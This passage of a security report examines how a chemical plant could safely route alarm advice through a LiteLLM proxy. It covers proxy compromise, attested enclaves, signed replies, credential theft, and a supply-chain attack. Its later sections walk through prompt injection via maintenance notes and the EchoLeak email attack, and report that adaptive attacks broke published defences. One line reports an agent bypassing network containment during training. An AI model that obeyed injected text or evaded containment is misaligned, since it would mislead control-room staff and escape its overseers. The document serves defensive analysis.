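The plant's firewall also helps because it allows the proxy to reach only the provider. This stops an attacker from using the redirection flaw to make the proxy send the provider key to an outside server. That protection disappears if an engineer has opened a cloud company's whole address range.

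A firewall wouldn't stop secrets from leaving in an ordinary reply. *InferD* (2026) describes a decoy that imitated a LiteLLM proxy and recorded what attackers sent. Some requests carried a program that would have searched cloud key stores for secrets and returned them in the reply to the same request. An operator who watched only for unusual outgoing connections would have missed the theft. The decoy never ran the program, so the study shows what the attackers were trying to do, but not how often such attacks succeed.

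### What an intruder with administrator rights could do

An attacker who takes over a LiteLLM server gains access to every provider key, the secrets that unlock its stored credentials, and every prompt and response passing through it (The Hacker News, 2026). For the plant, the bigger danger is that the attacker could change the model's advice.

An administrator can map the model name that the application uses to a different model, or to any server that the firewall lets the proxy reach. The application would send the same request and get a reply in the usual format, and the proxy's certificate would still be valid.

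Checks on the application's side catch some alterations but miss others. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports a test in which four coding agents without extra protection stopped none of 400 malicious changes. In one version of the attack, the router used a language model to rewrite the explanation to match the altered command, so a reader could not detect the change by comparing the two.

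Liu and colleagues tested a stricter check that blocked downloads from unlisted sites and the installation of unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 simple attacks and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But when the attacker knew about the check and placed the malicious code on a permitted site, every attack got through.

The plant's list of approved actions has the same weakness. If the list includes both "Check the cooling valve" and "Compare the sensor with the gauge", an intruder could replace the first with the second when the cooling valve sticks.

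### Sealing the proxy with attested hardware

AEGIS, the design by Xie and colleagues, is the strongest technical reply to the objection that a proxy concentrates risk. Some component between the application and the provider still has to handle readable text, but AEGIS is meant to keep that component so small and well isolated that an intruder who takes over the rest of the proxy gains much less.

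The design splits the proxy in two. A small relay carries the prompts and replies inside an enclave, a protected part of the processor. Everything else, including the management pages, accounts, billing and choice of provider account, stays outside on the ordinary machine, or host. The two halves exchange only short labels, keys and counts, never any part of a prompt or reply.

#### Measurement

An enclave is only useful if the client knows which program is inside. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the exact program loaded into it. This hash is the program's measurement. The operator publishes the source code and enters a signed record of it in a public log that doesn't allow deletions. The plant's engineers can read the source, build the program themselves and compute its measurement, *m**. The build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives the same program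 and so the same measurement.

A measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. Somebody still has to read the code, so Xie and colleagues kept the relay to 851 lines. Using a broader count for both systems, they found 1,236 lines in AEGIS and 10,434 in the nearest comparable open-source gateway.

#### Verification before release

A small program called a sidecar runs next to the application. At the start of each session, it sends the enclave a fresh random number, *n*. The enclave returns an attestation containing its measurement, that number and a hash of the certificate it is using for the encrypted connection. The sidecar checks the hardware signature and confirms that debugging is off. It then continues only if all three of these hold:

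- measurement in the attestation = *m**
- number in the attestation = *n*
- certificate hash in the attestation = hash of the certificate on the live connection

Each comparison prevents a different attack by the host. Without the measurement, the host could run an altered relay. Without the random number, it could replay an old attestation. Without the certificate hash, it could present a genuine enclave's attestation while ending the encrypted connection outside that enclave.

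The sidecar sends the alarm text only after all these checks succeed. Some other enclave gateways let the client run the checks after it has sent the text. The order also matters for replies that arrive in pieces, because an application may act on an early piece before the whole reply can be verified.

#### Fixed destinations

The relay's list of permitted provider addresses is part of the measured program. The host can choose an entry from the list but can't supply an address. The prototype has three valid entries, so the host's choice conveys at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per request, and all three lead to destinations the client has already reviewed. The list would have blocked the kind of redirection in CVE-2026-59823, because the relay sends nothing to servers that aren't on it.

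#### Tests and cost

Xie and colleagues tested four attacks: rewriting a command, swapping a software package, doing either only after a trigger, and scanning the traffic for secrets. All four worked against an ordinary proxy, but none worked against AEGIS. A recording of the traffic passing through the host contained only encrypted data. They also checked the order of the protocol's steps with ProVerif, a program for finding logical flaws in security protocols.

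The researchers planted ten faults in the relay to see whether a reader could find them. One coding assistant, Claude Code, found all ten, and another, Codex, found eight. One of the two that Codex missed was a destination mismatch, which the fixed list should prevent. The researchers treat this as a pilot and don't claim that a human review would find every fault.

AEGIS adds little delay. For a short request, it added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, but an ordinary proxy running the same relay added 3.7, so the enclave accounts for about 2. Opening a verified session takes another 12 milliseconds. A one-megabyte request added 52 milliseconds. The plant's requests are at most 4 kilobytes and its application waits 20 seconds for a reply, so control room staff would not notice the delay.

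### What AEGIS leaves open

The design assumes that the provider and its model are honest and that the hardware works as its maker claims. Other researchers have broken enclaves on some processors by observing side effects such as timing, and Xie and colleagues put such attacks out of scope.

The host can also still see the length and timing of every message. When a provider streams a reply word by word, an observer can often work out the length of each piece and reconstruct some of the text. Xie and colleagues point out that this is especially easy for a proxy's operator, whose own accounts supply plenty of examples to learn from. The plant could reduce the leak by asking for the whole reply at once and having the model return codes of equal length, though it would then lose the model's explanation.

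The host also keeps the provider keys and passes one to the enclave for each request, so an intruder on the host could steal a key as easily as before. The intruder could probably also pass the enclave a key to their own account with the same provider, and then read the plant's alarm text there if the provider shows customers their past requests.

The most serious difficulty for a plant is that AEGIS conflicts with the main reason for having a proxy. The relay passes text through unchanged and keeps no copy of it. It can't check requests against a schema, delete the fitter's name or log the advice. An operator could add these functions to the relay, but every addition makes the program longer, changes its measurement and requires another review. The operator could instead check and log the text on the application's side before the sidecar encrypts it. That would put the plant's single point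 of inspection in the data zone, where a fault or an intruder in the application could bypass it.

Moving the checks is probably acceptable for one application, but with fifty applications written by different teams, the company would have to trust fifty sets of checks, which is the problem a shared proxy should solve. AEGIS is also a prototype for Amazon's cloud, so a plant with its proxy in its own DMZ would have to adapt AEGIS to other hardware or route its alarm text through Amazon first.

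### Signed replies from the provider

If the provider signed each reply, the application could detect a change without trusting the proxy or its hardware. *VeriRouter* (2026) explains that a valid digital signature lets anyone detect changes to the signed message and shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed it. The signature doesn't show that the advice in the reply is true.

Its value also depends on what the signature covers. AEX, Guan's design, ties the complete reply to the request. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes signing less. In that design, the provider's side signs

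*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

where *s* is the session, *t* the turn within it, *q* the request and *c* the commands in the reply. H is a hash, and κ is a step that puts the content into a standard form first, so that a proxy can change the spacing or the order of fields without making the signature invalid. In the tests, the scheme didn't reject any honest traffic. Because the signature includes the session and the turn, a proxy also couldn't pass off an old reply as new. That would expose the case in which the plant's proxy reuses advice from an alarm eight minutes earlier.

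However, the signature does not cover ordinary prose, because the design is for agents that act on structured commands. The plant's advice is prose, so an intruder could replace "Compare the sensor with the gauge" with "No action needed" and the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the plant would have to ask the model to give the cause and action as a structured command, or the designers would have to extend the signature to the text, which they say is possible.

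| What an intruder on the proxy's host could do | Ordinary proxy | AEGIS | Signed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the alarm text and the advice | Yes | Only lengths and timing | Yes |
| Change the advice unnoticed | Yes | No | No, if the signature covers the advice |
| Send the text to a server of their own | Yes, if the firewall allows it | No | Yes, if the firewall allows it |
| Steal the provider key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
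| Delay or block a reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the operator of a safety-critical system could have only one of the two, signed replies would be the better choice, because wrong advice can hurt people in a way that leaked alarm text usually can't. Signed replies would also let the proxy keep inspecting and logging traffic.

Operators can't yet buy commands signed by the model provider. Liu and colleagues proposed that providers sign the model's name, the command, its details and a random number from the client, but to their knowledge no major provider offered this for commands in April 2026. Crosley, writing in October, described it as something providers still had to ship. An operator with enough business to negotiate a contract could ask for it, but smaller customers have to choose between an ordinary proxy and something like AEGIS.

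### Evidence that would settle the question

The LiteLLM flaws show that a popular proxy can have serious vulnerabilities, but not how often attackers break into self-hosted proxies. CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited one of the flaws but did not say how many victims there were. Even the number of LiteLLM users is unclear. ITPro gives 97 million downloads a month and Infosecurity Magazine gives almost 100,000. Neither figure measures how many proxies are running, because one organisation may download the software thousands of times and many developers use it as a library without running a proxy.

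The most useful evidence would compare the number of break-ins per year at organisations that run a proxy with the number at similar organisations whose applications call the provider directly. It would have to separate proxies that serve one application from those that serve a whole company, because the danger differs so much. By the same calculation as for safety functions, about 299 proxies would have to run for a year without a break-in to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below 1%. No single plant can collect that much data, but an insurer or a government agency could.

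A plant can learn about its proxy by attacking it. Check Point recommends including such proxies in security tests and confirming that users with limited roles cannot exceed their permissions. The plant could give its testers the advice application's internal key and see whether they can change a setting, reach an unlisted server or read the stored provider key. During simulator trials, the engineers could also alter some replies at the proxy, keeping to actions on the approved list, and count how many the application or the staff detect. If neither detects any, the plant has to treat the proxy as part of any protection its risk analysis expects from the staff, or stop counting on that protection.

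## Which credentials does the connection need, and what can a stolen one do?

The path to the model uses four credentials, and the least powerful is the internal key that the plant's testers would borrow. What a thief could do with each one depends on what it permits, where it works and how long it stays valid.

| Credential | Who holds it | What it permits | How to revoke it | What a thief could do |
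|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal key | The advice application | Requests to the proxy for one model, within limits | An administrator deletes or blocks it at the proxy | Send requests up to the limits, and exploit proxy flaws that need a valid key |
| Administrator key | The plant's administrators and the proxy | Creating internal keys, choosing models, changing settings | Replace it in the proxy's configuration | Redirect requests, change the advice, create more keys |
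| Provider key | The proxy | Calls to the provider's models, billed to the plant | Delete it in the plant's account with the provider | Use the models at the plant's expense from any network the provider accepts |
| Cloud identity | The machine that runs the proxy, if a cloud company hosts it | Whatever the administrators have attached to it, such as calling a model or reading stored secrets | Remove its permissions; tokens already issued may work until they expire | All of the same things, for as long as the thief can get tokens |

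According to GitGuardian's *LiteLLM API Key*, a LiteLLM administrator can revoke an internal key by logging in with the master key and deleting or blocking the internal key. A thief with the master key could revoke the advice application's key in the same way, cutting off the application. The thief could also create spare internal keys, which might keep working after the plant replaced the master key.

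A provider key lets its holder call the provider's models and bill the account. It doesn't show whether the plant or a thief sent a request, or which model answered it. Someone who steals only this key can't change the advice in the control room, because they aren't on the path between the application and the provider. With some providers, though, they could use the key to retrieve stored conversations or files, so the plant should turn off storage or restrict the key.

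### From a key in the code to a short-lived token

The weakest arrangement is to write the provider key into a program or its configuration file, because everyone who can read the code can then use the key. The operator can stop this only by revoking the key, since deleting it from the latest version leaves it in the version-control history and in any copies people have already made.

A better option is a secrets store, a separate service that keeps keys encrypted and releases one only to a program with permission to read it. The plant can change the key without editing any code, and the store's log shows which programs fetched it. But the program still receives a long-lived key, which an intruder can copy from its memory. The key can also end up in logs. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a fault that could write whole authorisation headers, including the keys, into spending records and monitoring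 data.

When programs use internal keys, only the proxy has to hold the provider key. GitGuardian notes that LiteLLM can enforce a budget, a rate limit and a list of allowed models for each internal key. At the plant, a thief with the advice application's key could send at most ten requests a minute and 2 megabytes a day, and only from the data zone. These limits don't restrict someone who steals the provider key, because that person can call the provider directly.

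The strongest common arrangement is workload identity federation, in which a machine exchanges a signed statement of its identity for a short-lived token, so the proxy stores no provider key. Okta, which sells identity software, describes a further protection that ties the token to a private key held by the program that received it. This prevents a thief from using a copied token on another machine, but an intruder who controls the original machine can probably still use it.

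### How the exchange works

An administrator first registers a rule with the provider. The rule might accept statements from the plant's identity server about a machine called "advice-proxy", and allow that machine to call one model and do nothing else. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The proxy asks its platform for a statement of identity. In a cloud, the platform can recognise the machine because it started it. On site, the plant's identity server needs another way to recognise the proxy, such as a private key in a security chip.
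2. The platform returns a signed statement that names the issuer, the machine, the intended recipient and an expiry time.
3. The proxy sends the statement to the provider's token service.
4. The token service verifies the signature with the platform's public key. It then checks the expiry time and recipient, and compares the issuer and machine with the registered rule.
5. If everything matches, the token service returns an access token with only the permissions in the rule.
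6. The proxy attaches this token to its requests in place of the provider key, and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

The proxy may also send statements to other services. Without the check on the recipient, one of those services could forward a statement it received to the provider and obtain a token in the proxy's name.

Federation adds some dependencies. If the token service has its own address, the plant's firewall needs another rule. The provider also needs the identity server's public keys. The plant should upload these by hand if it can, to avoid opening a port for the provider to fetch them. The clocks have to agree closely enough for the expiry times to work. If the token service fails, the advice stops when the last token expires. A proxy that renews a one-hour token after 30 minutes can keep working through a failure of up to half an hour.

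Amazon, Google and Microsoft all support short-lived credentials for models in their clouds. Amazon's can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, depending on the settings. Google's access tokens last an hour by default, and Microsoft's usually last between 60 and 90 minutes. All three also issue long-lived keys for some of their model services, so an operator that moves to short-lived tokens should disable any old keys.

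OpenAI and Anthropic have long used static keys for direct access to their models. An operator that buys from either should ask whether its account can use federation instead, and check that its proxy software supports it. The operator can also avoid a static key by buying either developer's models through a cloud company.

### How a key published in May led to a malicious release in October

In October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system published a version containing malware. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026) is the project's root-cause analysis, written by Jensen, its director of security, and Wang, one of its engineers.

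The attack began on 27 May, when somebody at the project mistakenly added a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to one deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the change and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they didn't revoke the master key.

An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after its publication. The agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and one with narrow permissions would have been enough. The token on the platform belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full rights. The attacker copied it and gained control of every repository. GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has completed two-factor login, so the attacker never needed a second factor, even for sensitive actions.

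The attacker then extracted secrets from the project's automated build system by adding code to internal repositories. These secrets included two engineers' GitHub tokens and tokens for several internal systems. The attacker searched those systems mainly for more keys, especially keys to model providers.

To publish a malicious version, the attacker had to change where the release system fetched its code. They first proposed the change in the normal way but couldn't get it approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the repository's protection. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The team had relaxed that rule the same week to get urgent fixes out faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used two of the stolen tokens to do this. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's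 token could have removed the rule anyway.

Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff noticed shortly before 13:00 and had the package frozen by 13:23. Removing the container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software, took until 14:20, because staff first had to wake the people with access to them.

The malware used Python's startup hooks to steal credentials and could load further code from outside, according to Microsoft's report *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026). A startup hook runs whenever Python starts, so the malware could steal a machine's credentials even if nobody used LiteLLM on it (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

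Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that the malware searched for cloud logins, browser passwords and the login files of several coding assistants. It also tried to read the provider credentials and model settings that a LiteLLM proxy keeps in its database. Socket, a security company that examined the code, warns that this shows the attackers' intent but doesn't prove that they succeeded against any particular proxy.

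At the example plant, the firewall would have stopped the malware on the proxy from sending the data it collected to the attackers' server, but it wouldn't have protected an engineer who installed the new version on an ordinary office computer to test it. Waiting before installing the new version would have protected both the proxy and the engineer. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company, has a filter that holds back new PyPI packages for three days. The company says none of the filter's users suffered harm, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026).

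### What a one-hour token would have changed

The credential in the file was used 136 days after publication. A one-hour token would have expired within an hour of publication. Even a static key would have been harmless by October if LiteLLM had replaced its keys every 90 days, since this one would have been replaced by 25 August at the latest.

Short-lived tokens would have done much less against the later steps. By 10 October, the attacker was inside a running platform that needed access to GitHub. If the platform had held a one-hour token with the owner's rights, the attacker could have used it until it expired and then taken the next one. Limiting the token to proposing changes in a few repositories would have helped far more. The build system had a similar weakness, because an attacker's code running there can request a token just as a genuine build can.

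The malicious release is the best evidence of this limit. LiteLLM had tightened its release process after the March attack and was publishing through PyPI's Trusted Publishers, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade article. Trusted Publishers is a form of workload identity federation, in which the build system presents a signed identity and PyPI returns a short-lived token for uploading. In October the identity was genuine, the token was valid and the release was signed, but the attacker had changed which code the build system was packaging.

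LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and announced on 15 November that it had stopped using a stored key to sign releases. The change leaves one less secret to steal, but it wouldn't have stopped the October release. The project's own system would sign the package, so the attacker didn't need to steal the key.

Short-lived tokens would have helped the victims in some cases. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, saw the attacker testing stolen AWS logins about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, according to Help Net Security, or after the package was uploaded, according to Martin. Either way, a token stolen at the start of that interval would have expired by then if it lasted one hour, but not if it lasted 12.

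An operator shouldn't rely on that gap, though. ITmedia reports that the malware could check stolen AWS logins itself and that a second component looked every hour for instructions to download more code. With it, an attacker could have requested fresh tokens from the infected machine.

### How many credentials leak, and what thieves do with them

Wiz uses the term "LLMjacking" for the theft of model access, in which criminals run AI models on someone else's cloud account and the victim pays. In October, the attacker checked whether the stolen AWS logins could reach models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Help Net Security adds that in a few cases the attacker also listed the account's users and access keys, which could have been preparation for more serious harm than a large bill.

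Most of the available counts come from companies that sell security products, and they measure different things. Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack on LiteLLM and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK reported close to 2,500 exposed organisations. The two figures are close, but neither is a count of working provider keys.

Wiz gives a figure of about 49,000 downloads for the October attack. The Vanguard USA (2026) attributes that figure to ClickPy, which tracks PyPI downloads. Like LiteLLM's other download figures, it isn't a count of organisations. According to Martin, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach as of 26 October.

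The plant should request a particular older version of LiteLLM, as the download figure suggests most installations did during the attack. Socket estimates that LiteLLM gets about 23 million downloads a week, so about 237,000 would be normal in the 104 minutes that the malicious version was on PyPI. Only about a fifth of that number received the malicious version. This comparison is rough because downloads vary through the day.

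Thieves can also act quickly. After the March attack, they began exploring some victims' AWS accounts within 24 hours, according to Wiz's findings in Assured Intelligence (2026). In October, the first tests came within about five hours. Two attacks aren't enough to show a trend, but an operator who checked its accounts once a month would have found out too late in either case.

### When the quota runs out

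For most companies, stolen model access is a financial loss. At the plant it could also take away the advice during an alarm.

If each request and its reply together use 1,500 tokens, 200 alarms a day use 300,000 tokens, or about 9 million a month. Strangers used 100 million tokens on the key leaked by Liu and colleagues, enough to supply the plant for about eleven months.

If the plant had set a monthly limit of 18 million tokens, the thief would use it up and the provider would refuse the plant's own requests until somebody raised the limit. Without a limit, the plant would keep getting advice, but its bill would grow. A limit on requests per minute could cause a less obvious failure, because the thief's traffic might leave enough room for the plant's requests on a quiet night but not during an upset, when the application sends many at once.

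The advice service should therefore have its own account or project with the provider, with limits that no other department shares. The plant could set an alert at 600,000 tokens a day, twice its normal use, and a spending limit well above that, so that staff have time to act before the service stops. The usage figures must come from the provider's records, because calls that a thief makes directly to the provider don't appear in the proxy's log.

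Revoking the stolen key also stops the service, because the plant uses the same key. The provider may revoke it before the plant does, since some providers automatically disable keys they find in public code. The control-room staff would then see the notice that advice is unavailable before anyone had told them about the theft.

At the example plant, the alarms and the trip don't need the provider key, so an engineer who suspects it has been stolen should revoke it at once. The decision would be much harder at a plant whose staff had come to depend on the model's advice. Somebody there would have to weigh the harm from leaving a thief in the account against the harm from a process upset handled without advice, probably with little information about either.

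### Replacing a key without stopping the service

Replacing a key on a schedule is called rotation. It needn't interrupt the service if the provider allows two keys to work at the same time. The plant could do it every 90 days, on a quiet shift:

1. An administrator creates a new provider key with the same permissions and limits as the old one, and puts it in the secrets store. The old key stays active.
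2. The proxy sends a test request with the new key. The administrator checks that the right account was billed and that the reply came back in the expected format.
3. The administrator switches the proxy to the new key and watches it for a day. If requests fail, the proxy goes back to the old key.
4. The administrator looks in the provider's records for any further use of the old key. Such use means that the plant has forgotten about a program or that somebody has stolen the key.
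5. The administrator revokes the old key and sends one request with it to confirm that the provider refuses it.
6. A second person records the refusal and closes the task.

The last two steps deal with LiteLLM's mistake in May, when staff identified the exposed keys but nobody made sure that all of them had stopped working.

Both keys should belong to the same organisation in the provider's records. In February 2026, some follow-up requests through LiteLLM failed because OpenAI had tied encrypted content in the earlier replies to one organisation, and the proxy sent the follow-ups with a different organisation's key. This wouldn't affect the plant's requests, which don't depend on earlier replies, but it could interrupt a service that holds longer conversations.

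After a theft, it is dangerous to leave old keys working while new ones are issued. Aqua, the company behind the Trivy security tool, had replaced its credentials after an earlier attack, but over a few days rather than all at once. Aqua says the attacker could have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). The attacker struck again on 19 March 2026, and that attack led to the theft of LiteLLM's publishing token.

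If the plant finds an intruder on its proxy, it should accept an interruption in service. An administrator first disables the connection to the provider and revokes all the credentials on the path at the same time, including any permissions attached to a cloud identity. The engineers then rebuild the proxy from a clean copy before creating new credentials. They also need to look for accounts and internal keys that nobody recognises. Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM's staff found an unexpected user account with a harmless-looking name in one of their own deployments.

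Somebody has to be available at any hour to revoke the service's credentials. LiteLLM's container images stayed online for almost an hour after PyPI had frozen the package, while staff tried to reach the right people. The plant could give one person on each shift the right to revoke credentials but not to create new ones, and have that person practise during the monthly drill. Anyone who stole that person's login could stop the advice but couldn't read or change it.

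## What still crosses a closed network boundary?

An attacker who can't steal a key or break into the proxy can still try to exploit the connections the plant opened on purpose. These carry maintenance notes to the model, advice back to the control room, and alarm text to the provider. The firewall filters them by address, port and direction, and the proxy's schema can't verify that a note is true. "Sensor replaced, old one reads high" and "Sensor replaced, new one reads high" have the same length and format, but the second could lead staff to distrust a real alarm.

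### Hostile text on the way in

Suppose somebody steals a contractor's login and adds a note to the maintenance database. The note passes every check on its way to the model, and the model's advice returns over a permitted connection. The note stays in the database, so the application sends it again with each new alarm on reactor 2 until the note no longer counts as recent.

The note could cause harm through prompt injection, in which the model follows text as an instruction although the application supplied it as data. The note could also contain a lie, for example that this batch of sensors reads 1.5 bar high. The lie could lead to bad advice even from a model that never followed instructions in a note.

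Databases have had a similar problem since the late 1990s called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never runs the text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's NCSC in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, and David C advises developers to limit the damage it can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. This is close to the strict view, but the argument comes from computer security, not functional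 safety.

The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could read the email along with internal files and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software would then contact that address without the employee clicking on it.

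A classifier trained to detect injected instructions missed the email, and a filter for outside links missed the link. The software also restricted which web domains it would contact, but one permitted Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that prompt injection can work against a widely used product, but not of how often it happens.

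The plant's zones would stop the last step of such an attack because the advice screen has no route to the internet. The screen should also show only plain text. However, the plant's one permitted destination could have the same weakness as Microsoft's. Many providers offer web search or code execution on their own machines. If a request turned on web search, an injected instruction could lead the model to put alarm text into a search or a web address, and only normal traffic to the provider would pass through the plant's firewall. The proxy should refuse any request that turns on these features.

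### How well the defences work

Test results depend heavily on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. One of the more promising defences is to mark outside text so the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that marking cut the success rate of their test attacks from more than 50% to below 2%. But in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them.

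David C accepts marking as a way to make attacks harder but is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always reword the text. Schwarz similarly points out that an input can steer a model without containing any of the strings a filter looks for.

David C puts more weight on safeguards outside the model, such as the plant's list of approved actions. The post also repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. If the plant wouldn't let a contractor put a message on the control-room desk during a high-pressure alarm, the contractor's note shouldn't influence the model's advice either. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, also examines the origin of the prompt as a design choice.

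The plant could follow the rule fairly closely by replacing free text with codes. A fitter would choose "pressure sensor replaced" and a date from a menu, so the note could not contain hidden instructions. An intruder could still record a replacement that never happened, but the engineers could check that against the stores record. But the model would no longer receive remarks such as "fitting was stiff, check for leaks", which are one of the main reasons for sending notes. If the plant keeps the free text, the advice screen should at least show who wrote the note and when.

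### What leaves the plant, and who may keep it

Besides the alarm text, readings and notes, each request contains the application's standing instructions. These are also sensitive if they include the list of approved actions, because the list shows how the plant responds to problems. A single request reveals little, but at 200 a day, a month's 6,000 requests could together reveal which equipment fails, how often, and when the plant is under heavy load.

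Providers keep requests partly to look for abuse. Under their standard terms for developers in 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft could keep prompts and replies for up to 30 days and Google for 55, while Amazon said its Bedrock service didn't store them. At the plant's rate, 55 days of requests would come to about 11,000. These terms change and often differ between a chatbot, a developer account and a negotiated contract, so the operator should keep a dated copy of the terms that apply to its account.

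Some providers offer zero data retention, which means they discard the text once they have replied, but often only to customers they approve. The operator needs to read the exceptions, which often include features that need storage, such as uploaded files, and anything the law requires the provider to keep. Some providers also keep requests that their abuse checks have flagged. A chemical plant should ask about this, because an alarm about a toxic or explosive substance might set off a check meant to catch requests about weapons.

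A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary developer accounts but not those with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September. Over those four and a half months, a plant with an ordinary account would have added about 27,000 pieces of alarm advice to the preserved data.

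Stored text can also leak by accident. Moia and colleagues mention a fault in open-source software used by ChatGPT that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details.

### What the plant can remove before sending

The surest protection is to send less data. Suppose the full prompt reads: "Northfield site, 9 March, 02:14. High pressure, reactor 2, 11.4 bar, trip at 12 bar. Contents styrene. R. Patel replaced sensor PT-204, a Norvik P30, yesterday. Work order 55813."

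| Detail | What the plant could send instead | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Site, fitter's name, work order | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Date and time | A random request number, which the application matches to the time | Patterns such as a nightly cleaning cycle |
| PT-204 | "Sensor A", which the application changes back in the reply | Almost nothing |
| 11.4 bar, trip at 12 bar | "95% of the trip limit" | The chance to check whether the pressure makes physical sense |
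| Norvik P30 | "Pressure sensor" | Known faults of that model |
| Styrene | "A liquid that can react with itself" | The hazards of that particular material |

The shorter prompt would be: "High pressure in a reactor, 95% of the trip limit. The contents can react with themselves. A fitter replaced sensor A yesterday." That is enough for the model to suggest comparing the sensor with the gauge. The prompt is much less useful if the cooling valve has stuck and the styrene has begun to polymerise, because it omits the material and the actual pressure. The first three changes are worth making at any plant. For the other three, engineers could run old alarms through the model with both the longer and shorter prompts and compare the advice.

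The provider bills the operator, so it knows whose alarms these are even if the operator removes the site's name. Removing the name helps more if someone later obtains the stored text without the account details.

Data can also leave through a connection that people don't expect to carry text. In September 2026, network filtering at OpenAI failed to contain an agent during training, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The example plant has a small opening because its proxy can send address lookups to the company's name server. The name in each lookup is a short piece of text that the name server may pass on to the internet, so the server should answer the proxy only for the provider's names.

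### What an observer can learn from encrypted replies

Even if nobody stores or leaks the text, somebody watching the network may be able to work out its subject from the size of each piece of a streamed reply, which encryption usually doesn't hide:

size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + a constant

An observer can record a sequence of sizes and pauses for each reply. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

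In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, tried to identify the subject of a question without recovering any words. They used 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to most of the 28 models they tested. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier using only the sizes of the encrypted packets and the pauses between them, and tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question left out of training.

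Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. For 13 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored 98% or more. For one of Amazon's models, the best score was 71%, the lowest of the 28.

The most alarming result is a projection. If only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without a false alarm for 17 of the models. McDonald and Bar Or warn that this extrapolates from their test data, and the margin is very thin. Their published figures fit a test set of about 2,340 unrelated questions. A single false alarm among those would mean about 4.3 in every 10,000. At 20% recall, the observer would correctly flag an average of 0.2 conversations in the same traffic,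 so precision would fall from 100% to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 4.3) ≈ 4%

This weakness in the evidence doesn't help the plant much. Its proxy sends only requests about alarms, so an observer doesn't need to pick out one conversation in 10,000.

### What providers did about Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply. Microsoft says in its blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025) that its fix reduces the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk.

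The measured improvement is smaller than that suggests. In tests on GPT-4o mini, random padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. The defences helped less on this model than on most. Microsoft's conclusion is reasonable for an observer searching for a rare topic in a huge volume of traffic, where even a few false alarms ruin the result, but it is less convincing for a connection that carries only one kind of request.

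iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research. This is only weak reassurance, because passive listening leaves little trace.

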